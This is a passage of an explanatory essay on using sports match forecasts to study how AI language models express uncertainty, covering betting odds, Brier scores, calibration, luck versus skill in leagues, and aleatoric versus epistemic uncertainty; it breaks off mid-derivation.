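# Sports forecasts as a test of how AI models communicate uncertainty

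## What does a 60% chance of winning mean, and how is such a forecast scored?

A sports forecast gives the probability of each possible result before the match begins. Bookmakers and statisticians have long made such forecasts. *AI World Cup 2026* (2026), a comparison of ten AI assistants, notes that people now also regularly ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to forecast real events. Sport is convenient for studying how well a model expresses its uncertainty because matches take place on known dates and in large numbers, the results are public, and the model's forecast can be compared with betting odds for most big matches.

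Suppose a user asks a chatbot who will win on Saturday, and it answers that the home side has a 60% chance. The result is uncertain for two different reasons. The better side can lose through bad luck, such as when a shot hits the post or a referee misses a foul. The model may also lack information about the line-ups. If it didn't search the web, its forecast may not account for an injury to the home side's best striker, even though the club announced it this morning.

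Uncertainty of the first sort is aleatoric (psychologists write "aleatory"). People attribute it to chance in the event itself, and it remains after the forecaster has used all the information considered available. Not knowing the line-ups is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and shrinks as the forecaster learns more. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, give a coin flip as a clear example of chance and a trivia question as a clear example of missing knowledge. They say that most events mix the two, and they treat the distinction as one that people draw in their minds, not as a fact about the world. People disagree about whether a match contains any chance that no amount of knowledge could remove.

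A 60% forecast alone does not separate the two. Suppose the home side's striker is equally likely to play or not, and the side wins 70% of the time with him and 50% without. Someone who hasn't seen the team sheet should say 60%, while someone who has should say 70% or 50%, depending on whether he is playing. Neither is mistaken, because a probability always depends on the forecaster's information set, meaning everything they know or could look up when making the forecast, and these two have different information sets.

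### From betting odds to probabilities

Bookmakers publish odds, which anyone can convert into probabilities. Decimal odds are the number by which the bookmaker multiplies a winning stake, so at odds of 2 a £10 bet that wins returns £20. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) defines the odds-implied probability as one divided by the odds, which is how often the bet would have to win for the bettor to break even.

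A real example comes from Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, who collected odds for all 104 matches of the tournament alongside forecasts from four language models. Their dataset, *wc2026 agents*, has these odds for Brazil against Japan in the round of 32:

| Result after 90 minutes | Decimal odds | 1 ÷ odds | Margin removed |
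|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil win | 1.74 | 0.575 | 0.552 |
| Draw | 3.80 | 0.263 | 0.253 |
| Japan win | 4.90 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| Total | | 1.042 | 1.000 |

Exactly one of the three results must happen, so the probabilities ought to add up to 1. The inverse odds add up to 1.042. The extra 4.2% is the bookmaker's margin, or overround, and it averaged about 5% over the tournament. Dividing each entry by 1.042 takes it out and leaves market probabilities of roughly 55%, 25% and 20%. (Brazil won 2–1.)

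Simple division assumes that the bookmaker spreads the margin proportionally over the three results. Shin's procedure instead starts from a 1993 model in which bookmakers set odds to allow for bettors who have inside information. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) compares the two methods on ten seasons of Spanish league football. Simple division tends to give draws a higher probability, while Shin's procedure tends to favour a home or away win as that result becomes likelier. For the Brazil–Japan odds, Shin's formula gives about 55.8%, 25.0% and 19.2%, each within one percentage point of the figure from simple division. If Shin's assumption about insiders held, we would expect the size of the margin to correlate with the accuracy of the odds. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) reports no significant correlation,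 which is some reason to doubt the assumption.

The choice of bookmaker and the time at which the odds are taken matter more. The evening before the match, Sports Illustrated's *Brazil vs. Japan Prediction, Odds, Best Prop Bet for World Cup* (2026) listed another bookmaker's odds, in American notation, as −150 for Brazil, +290 for the draw and +420 for Japan. These are decimal odds of 1.67, 3.90 and 5.20, which imply probabilities of about 57%, 24% and 18% after removing the margin. The market probability is therefore precise only to within a couple of percentage points.

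A team's chance of winning also depends on what counts as winning. The odds above apply to the score after 90 minutes, but a drawn knockout match goes on to extra time and perhaps penalties. Sports Illustrated gave separate odds for reaching the next round, with an "implied probability" of 76.19% for Brazil, or about 73% after removing the bookmaker's margin. The same bookmaker was giving Brazil a 57% chance of winning within 90 minutes and a 73% chance of going through. A user who asks a chatbot who will win could mean either one.

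### Calibration and resolution

A 60% chance of winning implies that the team will fail to win about 4 in 10 such matches, so one loss does not show that the forecast was wrong. A single result is also too little evidence to tell whether 60% was a better forecast than 50% or 75%. Calibration is checked over many matches by the same forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, teams given a 60% chance win about 60% of the time, and the same match between forecast and frequency holds at 30%, 80% and other levels.

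Calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. Tannenbaum and colleagues imagine a person who gives every baseball team a 50% chance of winning its game. An arbitrarily chosen team wins about half the time, so this person is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish likely winners from likely losers. Useful forecasts also need resolution, which is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate the events that happen from the events that don't. A forecaster with good resolution says 70% about some teams and 30% about others, and the first group wins more often.

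Counting correct picks measures neither property well. A forecaster who always gives the favourite a 51% chance gets as many picks right as one who always gives it 99%, though the second claims to be far more certain.

### The Brier score and its floor

The most common way to score the probability itself is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather research journal in 1950. For an event with two outcomes, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast of a home win scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the home side wins and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

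The squaring has a purpose. Suppose the home side's true chance is 60% and the score were the plain distance instead. Then an honest 60% would cost 0.48 on average, and a forecaster who claimed 100% would do better, at 0.40. Plain distance rewards exaggeration. With the square, honesty is the best policy, and a little algebra shows why. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is

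p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The second term is the penalty for getting the probability wrong, and it is zero when f equals p. The first term does not depend on f. At p = 0.6 it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so no forecaster can have an expected score below 0.24 while the true probability is 60%. A lucky run can bring the average score below that for a while, but not in the long run. Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026), in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*, prove the same result for a population of cases with different probabilities, and call the part that no forecaster can reduce "irreducible uncertainty".

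Someone who says 50% about this match has an expected score of 0.25, only 0.01 worse than the best possible forecast. Someone who says 90% has an expected score of 0.33, so overclaiming is penalized much more heavily than saying 50%. To rule out luck, the average gap between two forecasters should usually be at least roughly twice its standard error. For the 60% and 50% forecasters, that would take nearly 400 matches like this one, and a World Cup has 104.

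The floor also depends on what the forecaster knows. In the striker example, the best forecast without the team sheet is 60% and the floor is 0.24. With the team sheet, the floor is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on days when he plays and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on days when he doesn't, which averages 0.23. Knowing the line-up lowers the floor by 0.01, which is exactly the variance of the better-informed forecasts, since they sit 0.1 above or below 0.6. Nakatani and Hashimoto show that this equality is general. When a forecaster makes the best use of extra information, the expected Brier score falls by as much as the variance of the forecasts rises. So "irreducible" here means irreducible given the forecaster's information, and we have to measure how low the floor goes in a particular sport with the best information people actually have.

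Murphy's decomposition expresses the Brier score in terms of the two properties from the previous section. The score equals the uncertainty in the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution. If half the chosen teams in a season of baseball games have a true 70% chance of winning and half have a 30% chance, they win half their games overall, so the uncertainty term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

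| Forecaster | Miscalibration penalty | Resolution credit | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| States 70% or 30%, correctly | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| States 90% or 10% for the same teams | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who states 90% and 10% sorts the teams well but scores no better than the one who always states 50%, because the exaggerated probabilities cancel the benefit of sorting them. A user would want to know which kind of forecaster they have, and a single Brier score doesn't show this.

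Football needs a version with three outcomes, which squares the error on each of the three probabilities and adds up the squares. A forecast of 55% home win, 25% draw and 20% away win scores 0.45² + 0.25² + 0.20² = 0.305 if the home side wins, 0.905 after a draw and 1.005 after an away win. At the 2026 World Cup, the market's 55/25/20 forecast for Brazil against Japan scored about 0.30 when Brazil won. In the next round, one of the models that Ding and colleagues tested gave the same probabilities for Brazil against Norway, and its forecast scored 1.005 when Norway won 2–1. The difference between the two scores does not show that the first forecast was better.

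If 55/25/20 are the true probabilities, the expected score is 0.55 × 0.305 + 0.25 × 0.905 + 0.20 × 1.005 = 0.595, which is also 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. A uniform guess of one third each scores 0.667 whatever the result. The best possible forecast of such a match therefore beats that by an average of 0.072, on a scale from 0 to 2. Nobody can observe the true probabilities, so the market's figures stand in for them.

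Published figures use both versions, often under the same name, and it is easy to misread them. Nakatani and Hashimoto use the two-outcome form, where 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible and a fifty-fifty guess gets 0.25. Ding and colleagues use the three-outcome sum, and so do Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, another test of language models on the same World Cup. The market's average over that tournament in the data of Ding and colleagues was 0.469. A reader who took this for a two-outcome score would think the market had done far worse than a coin. On its own scale it is comfortably better than the 0.667 of a uniform guess. (Some authors also add up the squares for both sides of a two-outcome event, which simply doubles the number.)

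Scores from different sets of matches don't compare well either, because the lowest score a forecaster can expect depends on how even the matches are. In the two-outcome form, it is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for one with a 90% favourite. The market scored 0.486 over the 72 group matches of the World Cup and 0.431 over the 32 knockout matches. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to seeding, which they think concentrated mismatches in the knockout rounds. That may be right, but luck alone could easily produce a gap of that size over 32 matches.

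### Log loss, calibration error and stated confidence

Log loss and expected calibration error are often reported alongside the Brier score. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result. The penalty is 0.60 for giving the eventual winner a 55% chance and 1.61 for giving it 20%, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Expected calibration error groups forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share that came true, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. The baseball forecaster who always states 50% has an expected calibration error of about zero, which is a good reason not to rely on that measure alone.

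Verbalized confidence is a language model's own statement, in numbers or words, of how sure it is. Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes for each possible next word, and the two need not agree. A stated confidence is also not always a forecast. Schröder and colleagues had each model give probabilities for home win, draw and away win, and separately rate its overall confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. They do not treat that rating as the probability that the model's pick is correct. A model could sensibly give Brazil a 55% chance with high confidence if it had checked the line-ups and the odds and found an open match, or with low confidence if it had checked nothing.

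## How much of a sporting result is luck?

The lowest expected Brier score a forecaster can achieve is lower in some sports than in others. To measure the difference, researchers have tried to separate luck from skill using league tables, betting odds and long records of who beat whom. Their answers seem to conflict. One group concludes that a typical baseball game is close to a coin flip, while another finds little sign of luck in any sport. Most of the disagreement comes from their different definitions of "luck".

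### Luck in a league table

If all the teams in a league were equally good and every game were a fair coin flip, some teams would still finish above others by luck. Statisticians measure the spread in their results by its variance, or by the square root of the variance, the standard deviation (SD). One fair coin flip has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and over g games the variance of a team's win percentage is 0.25/g.

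Real league tables spread wider than this because some teams are better than others. If talent and luck are independent, their variances add up:

observed variance = talent variance + luck variance

The league table gives the observed variance and the formula gives the luck variance, so subtraction leaves the variance of talent. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports*, a post on a statistics blog, quotes the baseball analyst Phil Birnbaum, who credits this method to another analyst, Tom Tango. For Major League Baseball (MLB), where teams play 162 games, the calculation goes like this:

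1. The observed SD of win percentages is 0.070, or about 11 wins a season.
2. The SD from luck alone is √(0.25/162) = 0.039, or about 6 wins.
3. The SD of talent is √(0.070² − 0.039²) = 0.058, or about 9 wins.

Luck therefore accounts for about 31% of the variance in the final table (0.039² divided by 0.070²).

Teams in the NFL, the American football league, now play only 17 games a season, so luck alone gives an SD of √(0.25/17) = 0.121 in win percentage, three times the figure for baseball. *Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League Baseball* (Palmer, 2017) separates luck from talent in the same way for several leagues, decade by decade. It gives an SD of 3.07 for NFL teams' wins from 2010 to 2015, when the season had 16 games. That is 0.192 as a win percentage, and taking out the luck leaves 0.146 for talent. If the spread of talent hasn't changed since, luck makes up about 41% of the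 variance in a 17-game season.

Palmer's figures, in wins per season, allow a comparison with basketball's NBA and with baseball a century earlier:

| League and seasons | Observed SD | Luck SD | Talent SD | Luck's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLB, 1901–1910 | 16.49 | 6.07 | 15.33 | 14% |
| MLB, 2011–2016 | 10.95 | 6.36 | 8.91 | 34% |
| NBA, 2010–2016 | 12.58 | 4.45 | 11.76 | 13% |
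| NFL, 2010–2015 | 3.07 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 42% |

The last column makes the NFL look far more random than the NBA, but this is almost entirely because an NBA team plays 82 games a season. Palmer's estimates of the SD of talent, measured in win percentage, are similar for the two leagues, at about 0.140 in the NFL and 0.150 in the NBA, compared with 0.055 in baseball. *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) also warns against judging a league by its spread of win percentages, which reflects both the randomness of the game and the length of the season.

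Another way to detect skill is to check whether teams' results persist. *Luck and the Law* (Getty, Li and colleagues, 2018), which the fantasy-sports company FanDuel partly funded, compared teams' records in the first half of a season with their records in the second. Among the four big North American leagues, basketball was closest to pure skill and ice hockey closest to luck. The NFL also came out as mostly skill, despite its short season. The paper offers no explanation for the NFL result, which fits badly with the 42% in the table.

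### One match and a whole season

Luck matters much more in a single game than over a season. Palmer estimates that the difference in skill between two baseball teams on a given day, including home advantage and the starting pitchers, is worth about one run. The run difference also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of more than four runs.

Over many games, talent adds up faster than luck. A baseball team one SD better than average gains 0.055 wins per game, so its advantage grows in proportion to the number of games, while the SD from luck grows only with the square root of that number. After one game, the advantage is 0.055 wins and the SD from luck is 0.5. After 81 games both are 4.5 wins, and after 162 the advantage is about 9 wins and the SD from luck is about 6.4. In the NBA and NFL, the two are equal after only about a dozen games.

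Tango turned this crossing point into a rule for estimating how good a team really is. With the slightly larger talent SD of 0.058, luck and talent are equal after 74 baseball games, so the rule adds 74 games of average play, 37 wins and 37 losses, to a team's record. A team that finishes 100–62 becomes 137–99, a win percentage of 0.581, or 94 wins in a full season. A team that starts 2–6 becomes 39–43, or 0.476.

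The rule adds the same number of average games to a short record as to a long one. Birnbaum doubted it until he did the algebra. If t² is the variance of talent, the best estimate after g games keeps a fraction t²/(t² + 0.25/g) of the team's distance from average. Multiplying top and bottom by g/t² turns this into g/(g + 0.25/t²), which is the effect of adding 0.25/t² average games to the record. That number doesn't depend on g, and for baseball it is 74.

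Actual records show the fall towards average that the rule implies. Palmer found 105 teams since 1901 that won 98 to 100 games, and they averaged 90.7 wins the following season. In his simulation, where he knew each team's true strength, teams with that many wins had a true strength of 92.5 wins on average. Palmer attributes the drop to luck, but part of it probably comes from changes to teams over the winter, which he estimates have an SD of about seven wins.

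Knockout rounds bring back much of the luck that a long season averages out. A team with a 55% chance of winning each game wins a best-of-seven series only 61% of the time. When Palmer simulated baseball seasons that ended in an eight-team playoff, the best team in the league won the championship 22% of the time.

### Football and other sports

Football needs a small change to the method because matches can end in a draw and a win earns three points. Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, start from the share of home wins, draws and away wins in a season. They assume that these shares apply equally to every team, and calculate how much the final points totals would then vary. Their skill coefficient is

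φ = (observed variance − variance expected from luck) / observed variance

φ is talent's share of the variance, or 1 minus the luck share in the table above. It would be around 0 in a league of equal teams, and the closer it is to 1, the more the final standings reflect skill. It can be negative if teams finish closer together than chance alone would put them, as in Algeria's 2014–15 football season, when φ was −1.93.

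Aoki and colleagues applied the coefficient to 1,503 seasons in 198 leagues of basketball, volleyball, football and handball. In football, φ was around 0.80 in Spain (so luck made up roughly 20% of the variance in final points), 0.77 in the English Premier League (23%) and 0.63 in Brazil (37%). Basketball had the highest values of the four sports. The NBA's was above 0.95 in every season, which is hard to reconcile with the value of about 0.87 implied by Palmer's figures.

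They also simulated seasons between equal teams to see how large φ could get by chance. In about 7% of football seasons and 18% of handball seasons, φ fell within that range. In Spain, they had to remove only about three of the 20 teams on average (nearly always including Real Madrid and Barcelona) before the rest of the table was statistically indistinguishable from random. That doesn't prove the other 17 were equally good. One season is a small sample, and removing the teams furthest from the average would shrink the spread even in a league decided by luck alone.

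Luck affects results more in football than in basketball because football teams score so rarely. The matches in this study averaged 2.62 goals. *Match predictions in soccer* (2024) also points out that, with so few goals, a few actions and refereeing decisions can decide the result. In basketball each side scores dozens of times, so one lucky shot seldom matters.

### The chance that the better team wins

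A league table reveals little about any one match, so *How Often Does the Best Team Win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) uses betting odds from about ten seasons of the NFL, NBA, MLB and NHL (ice hockey). Odds carry more information than results because they show how likely each result was.

They first checked whether the market probabilities were accurate. For each league, they sorted the games by probability into ten equal groups and compared the number of home wins the odds implied in each group with the actual number (a Hosmer–Lemeshow test). In all four leagues the differences were small enough to be due to chance, so they treated the market probabilities as the true ones.

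This is harder to reconcile with the paper's finding that home teams in every league won less often than the odds implied. In the NBA, for instance, the odds gave home teams an average win probability of 61.5%, but they won 59.5% of games. A gap of that size over more than 13,000 games is unlikely to be luck. If the averages from the odds still include the bookmaker's margin, removing it would eliminate more than half of the gap.

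Lopez and colleagues then estimated each team's strength from the odds. In their model, the log-odds of a home win (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) equal the difference between the two teams' strengths, plus home advantage, plus an error for anything specific to that game. Strengths can change from week to week and between seasons. They then picked a season, a week and two teams at random, removed home advantage, and calculated the chance that the better team would win. They did this 1,000 times for each league.

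| League | Median chance that the better team wins, neutral site | Chance of beating an equal team at home | Brier score of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 67% | 62.0% | 0.194 |
| NFL | 64% | 58.9% | 0.226 |
| NHL | 57% | 55.5% | 0.242 |
| MLB | 56% | 54.0% | 0.241 |

The "better" team here is the one more likely to win that particular game, so a weaker club with an excellent pitcher that day may count as better. Even by this definition, the better baseball team almost never had more than a 75% chance of winning at a neutral site. In the NBA, the better team had more than a 75% chance in 27% of pairings.

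The Brier scores show roughly how low a forecaster with the betting market's information can score in each sport. In baseball and hockey, that is less than 0.01 below the 0.25 a forecaster would get by giving each team a 50% chance.

We can check these scores against the league tables. Palmer approximates a team's chance of winning as one half plus the difference between the two teams' win percentages. Over random pairings, the variance of that chance is twice the variance of talent. Knowing the teams' talent lowers the floor by that amount, and knowing who is at home lowers it by the square of the home advantage. This gives 0.242 for baseball and 0.19 for basketball, very close to the market's scores even though the two methods use different data. The NFL figure, 0.20, is a worse match, but the NFL also has by far the fewest games.

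### How far to trust the odds

Economists have long known that betting odds contain an error called the favourite–longshot bias. Bettors tend to overvalue outsiders and undervalue favourites, so bets on outsiders lose more money on average than bets on favourites. The simple division used for the Brazil–Japan odds doesn't correct for this, so it underestimates the favourite's chance. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* finds the bias in the odds for 90,014 football matches from 2012 to 2024, though it is weaker for draws.

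The bias doesn't always run in that direction. *Integrity at Stake* (2026), a study of suspicious football betting, lists several papers that found the same bias in European football and others that found favourites overvalued. The direction may depend on the number of possible outcomes and on how strong the favourite is. Where favourites win more often than the odds imply, a measure of luck based on the odds is slightly too high. This probably had little effect on the comparison of the four American leagues, because Lopez and colleagues found no mismatch between odds and results in any of them.

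More recent evidence comes from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a team wins, so a price of 60 cents corresponds to a 60% chance. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) analysed about 23 million trades on NBA, MLB and NHL games from March to May 2026. Between four hours and half an hour before the end of a game, prices closely matched how often teams won, but in the last ten minutes they did not. Hockey teams priced at 10 to 40 cents then almost never won.

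The sample is smaller than it sounds, because every trade on a game depends on the same result and the data cover less than three months. But the late errors don't matter much for a forecast made before the match, and there is good evidence that market probabilities are close to calibrated.

### Why equal teams look lucky

We can't tell from baseball's 56% alone whether the game itself is full of chance or the teams are almost equally good, but both seem to play a part. Palmer thinks that hitting a round ball with a round bat adds a lot of variability. The teams are also close in strength. On the log-odds scale that Lopez and colleagues use, team strengths are spread 3.6 times as widely in the NBA as in MLB.

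In baseball, luck's share of the variance in team wins rose from 14% in 1901–1910 to 34% in 2011–2016 because teams became more evenly matched. The standard deviation of talent fell from about 15 wins a season to about 9, while the standard deviation from luck stayed at about 6.

The same would happen in chess, which has no dice or bouncing balls. If two players are equally strong, nobody can do better than a fifty-fifty forecast of who wins a decisive game between them. Whether luck decided the game is partly a matter of definition.

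### A narrower meaning of luck

Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, define luck in a way that leaves out upsets between closely matched opponents. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which a competitor's chance of winning rises smoothly with its advantage in strength and approaches 100% if the advantage is large enough. They add two parameters:

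chance of winning = α/2 + (1 − α) × 1/(1 + e^(−βs))

Here s is the difference in strength, on a scale where a typical pair of competitors is 1 apart. The luck parameter α works as if a coin toss decided a fraction α of the games and skill decided the rest. With α = 0.10, even an infinitely good team would lose 5% of its games. The depth of competition β measures how unequal the competitors are, as the number of skill levels between a typical pair. A side that is one level better wins 73% of the time.

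They fitted the model to results from sports and games, from human hierarchies such as university hiring, and from contests between animals. They estimated a depth of 1.01 and a luck of 0.13 for the NBA, and a depth of 1.73 and a luck of 0.04 for men's international football. Captive mice had a depth of 26 and a luck of 0.25. Their ranking was very clear, but low-ranking mice still sometimes won.

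These figures are consistent with the ones from betting odds. When two NBA teams differ in strength by a typical amount, the formula gives the stronger one about a 70% chance of winning, close to the median of 67% that Lopez and colleagues found. Of the underdog's 30%, only about 6.5 percentage points come from the imaginary coin toss. The other 23 or so come from the teams being fairly close in strength. Tango's method counts all 30 points as luck, and so would most fans. Jerdee and Newman acknowledge that the word can be used that way, but they reserve it for the chance of beating an infinitely good opponent.

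Their data also can't show how much of this narrower kind of luck there is in sport. In a league of similar teams, a higher α and a lower β have almost the same effect, since both pull the probabilities towards 50%. The two can be told apart only in very one-sided contests, which are rare in sports leagues. For most of the sports and games they studied, an α of zero remains plausible, but so do values well above zero. Even in Scrabble, where players draw their tiles at random, the estimate of α was only 0.09.

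Jerdee and Newman left draws out of their football figures. The figures also cover national teams, which vary far more in quality than the clubs in one division, so the depth is probably lower in a domestic league.

Jerdee and Newman tested their models on matches they had not used to fit them, and none of the models did much better than a coin toss in the sports and games with the lowest depth. For someone forecasting a single match, this is the same difficulty that Tango and Lopez measured, although Jerdee and Newman don't call it luck.

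## Is the uncertainty about a match really irreducible?

The betting market's Brier score of 0.241 in baseball measures how well bettors can forecast a game with the information they have now, which doesn't rule out better forecasts. If measuring how tired each pitcher's arm was brought the score down to 0.23, some of the uncertainty that had looked like luck would turn out to have come from missing information.

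Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, make this objection in a general form, mostly with predictions about people's lives in mind. They argue that any statement about irreducible error is conditional on an information set. A forecaster may lack relevant facts, measure them badly or combine them with the wrong formula, and all of these can improve. Only the error left after every such improvement would be aleatoric in their strict sense, and nobody can tell when they have reached that point. So on their view we can say how predictable something is with current data and technology, but not that it is unpredictable.

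Laplace remarked in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature. If he was right, a football match involves no chance in the strict sense, but that doesn't help someone who has to forecast the match before it is played.

### The same match at four moments

Suppose the home side's doubtful striker from the earlier example has a sore hamstring on Monday, and not even the club doctor knows whether he will be fit. The side has a 60% chance of winning, and whether he plays is a matter of chance as far as anyone can tell.

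An hour before kick-off, the clubs publish their line-ups, and the striker is included. The best public forecast rises to 70%. A chatbot that hasn't searched for the line-ups should still say 60%. Its doubt about the striker now counts as missing knowledge because one search would settle it, even though the chatbot itself hasn't changed.

Suppose the home goalkeeper hurts his wrist during the warm-up and decides to play anyway. Suppose also that a side hides a problem like this in one match out of five, and that its chance of winning is then 62% instead of 72%. The public forecast should stay at 70%, the weighted average of the two, while the club's physiotherapist should say 62%. A bettor's uncertainty about the wrist is harder to classify. It seems epistemic because somebody knows about the injury, but no bettor can find out before kick-off, so for betting purposes it works exactly like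 chance.

The first-half goals are a matter of chance at kick-off, but they are public knowledge by half-time. Suppose the home side leads at half-time in 45% of such matches and wins 92% of those, is level in 35% and wins 64% of those, and is behind in 20% and wins 31% of those. Its chance of winning at kick-off is the weighted average, 70%. Anyone who still says 70% at half-time is missing the half-time score, which didn't exist at kick-off.

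| Moment | Striker's fitness | Goalkeeper's wrist | First-half goals | Second-half goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Chance | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Line-ups published | Public | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Kick-off | Public | Known inside the club | Chance | Chance |
| Half-time | Public | Known inside the club | Public | Chance |

Knowing the line-ups lowers the expected Brier score by 0.01, knowing about the wrist lowers it by 0.0016, and knowing the half-time score lowers it by 0.053. Most of what a forecaster could learn about this match is therefore available only at half-time.

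*Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) builds this dependence into its definition of forecastability, which is the most that a declared set of information can reduce expected log loss at a given time before the event, compared with a forecast that ignores that information. In the striker example, knowing the team sheet cuts expected log loss from 0.673 to 0.652, so forecastability is 0.021. Catt stresses that forecastability depends on the information the forecaster declares as well as on the series of events.

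### What researchers mean by the two words

Machine-learning researchers often define the two kinds of uncertainty by whether they are reducible. The widely cited survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses this definition. Problems arise when researchers turn it into formulas.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, reviewed the formulas and found that some contradict each other. In their simplest example, a forecaster has ruled out every possibility except two: either the event is certain or it is impossible. A fan who missed last night's match is in this position, since the home side has either won or not. The main definitions of epistemic uncertainty give very different answers for this fan:

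| Epistemic uncertainty is... | For the fan who missed the match |
|---|---|
| how much the remaining possibilities disagree | as high as it can be |
| how many possibilities remain | close to zero |
| how far the case lies from the data seen so far | dependent on how many similar matches the fan has seen |

Researchers disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster assumes that the chance of winning rises in a straight line with the gap in league points, when the true relation is a curve. Even with unlimited data, the straight line would leave some error. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because more data can't remove it, while others call it epistemic because a better formula could. Many also define epistemic uncertainty as whatever remains after subtracting the aleatoric part, so disagreement about the aleatoric part carries over to the epistemic part.

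Work on language models has given "aleatoric" and "epistemic" further meanings. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), aleatoric uncertainty includes the variety among correct answers, or among correct phrasings of one answer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) sorts a model's wrong answers into "epistemic" ones, where the reasoning was confident, and "aleatoric" ones, where the model hedged or admitted that it lacked information. This nearly reverses ordinary usage, in which lacking information is the standard case of epistemic uncertainty.

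Even if researchers agreed on a formula, the estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty would still be strongly correlated in practice. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post by Kirchhof and the same co-authors, cites a test of twelve estimation methods by Mucsányi and colleagues. Under every method, the two estimates had a rank correlation between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 would mean that they put all cases in the same order. A user can't learn much from seeing two such similar rankings separately. Kirchhof and colleagues would still keep the two terms as rough labels, as long as people explain what they mean by them.

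### A choice made by the forecaster

Engineers had already debated whether uncertainty is really irreducible. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The label then reflects a decision about what to work on. According to Chabridon's lecture slides (2020), using the label this way helps reduce uncertainty in the near term and makes the analysis more transparent to decision-makers.

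This fits the four moments well. Uncertainty about the striker's fitness is epistemic for a chatbot with a search tool and aleatory for one without. Kirchhof and colleagues apply the idea to conversations. A chatbot's uncertainty counts as epistemic while it can still ask the user questions, becomes aleatory when it stops asking, and becomes epistemic again if it generates another question.

Some engineers keep a firmer distinction. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, accept that the two kinds of uncertainty often coexist and interact. But in their view the two have different sources and fundamentally different meanings, and an engineer is "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality". Their example is the wind on a building, which is random, while an engineer's statistical model of it is also uncertain because it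 rests on limited records. The two views give the same labels here, since nobody can look up the gusts of the next fifty years. The labels differ for something like the goalkeeper's wrist, where the missing fact exists but the forecaster can't get it.

### Fixing the task and the deadline

The best reply to all this comes from Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They are critics of the two terms too, and would rather replace them, because researchers have attached too many different quantities to just two words. But they show that a split into reducible and irreducible uncertainty is well defined for anyone who first specifies three things:

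1. a loss function, which says how much each error costs
2. a method for turning data into forecasts
3. a policy for gathering further data

Total uncertainty is the loss the forecaster expects now. The irreducible part is the loss they would still expect after gathering all the data the policy can supply, and the reducible part is the difference between the two.

Suppose we measure uncertainty about Saturday's match by the expected Brier score, and the forecaster will read the team sheet before kick-off. On Monday the expected score is 0.24. Reading the team sheet would lower it to 0.23, so 0.01 of the uncertainty is reducible and 0.23 is irreducible. Watching the first half would reduce the uncertainty much further, but the forecast is due at kick-off.

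In most machine-learning problems, data collection can continue indefinitely, and Bickford Smith and colleagues admit that the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data usually can't be computed. They recommend estimating how much a finite amount of new data would help. This is easy for match forecasts because there is little useful public information to gather before kick-off, and the deadline is exact.

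I doubt Yan and Rahal would object to any of this. Calling the uncertainty "irreducible by kick-off, using public information" is close to the tentative wording they ask for, and it makes no claim about the limits of human knowledge.

### Two matches at 60%

A forecaster can also be unsure of the probability itself. Statisticians often describe this uncertainty with a Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which spreads belief over every chance of winning from 0 to 100%. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the forecast. α and β work roughly like counts of the wins and failures to win that the forecaster has already seen.

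Suppose a forecaster gives each of two home sides a 60% chance of winning. The first match is between famous clubs with a well-known gap in strength, and the forecaster's belief about the home side's true chance is Beta(600, 400). The forecaster knows little about the sides in the second match, so the belief is Beta(6, 4). With 95% probability, the first home side's true chance lies between about 57% and 63%, and the second's between about 30% and 86%.

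If a win counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the variance of the result is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in both matches. It splits into two parts:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

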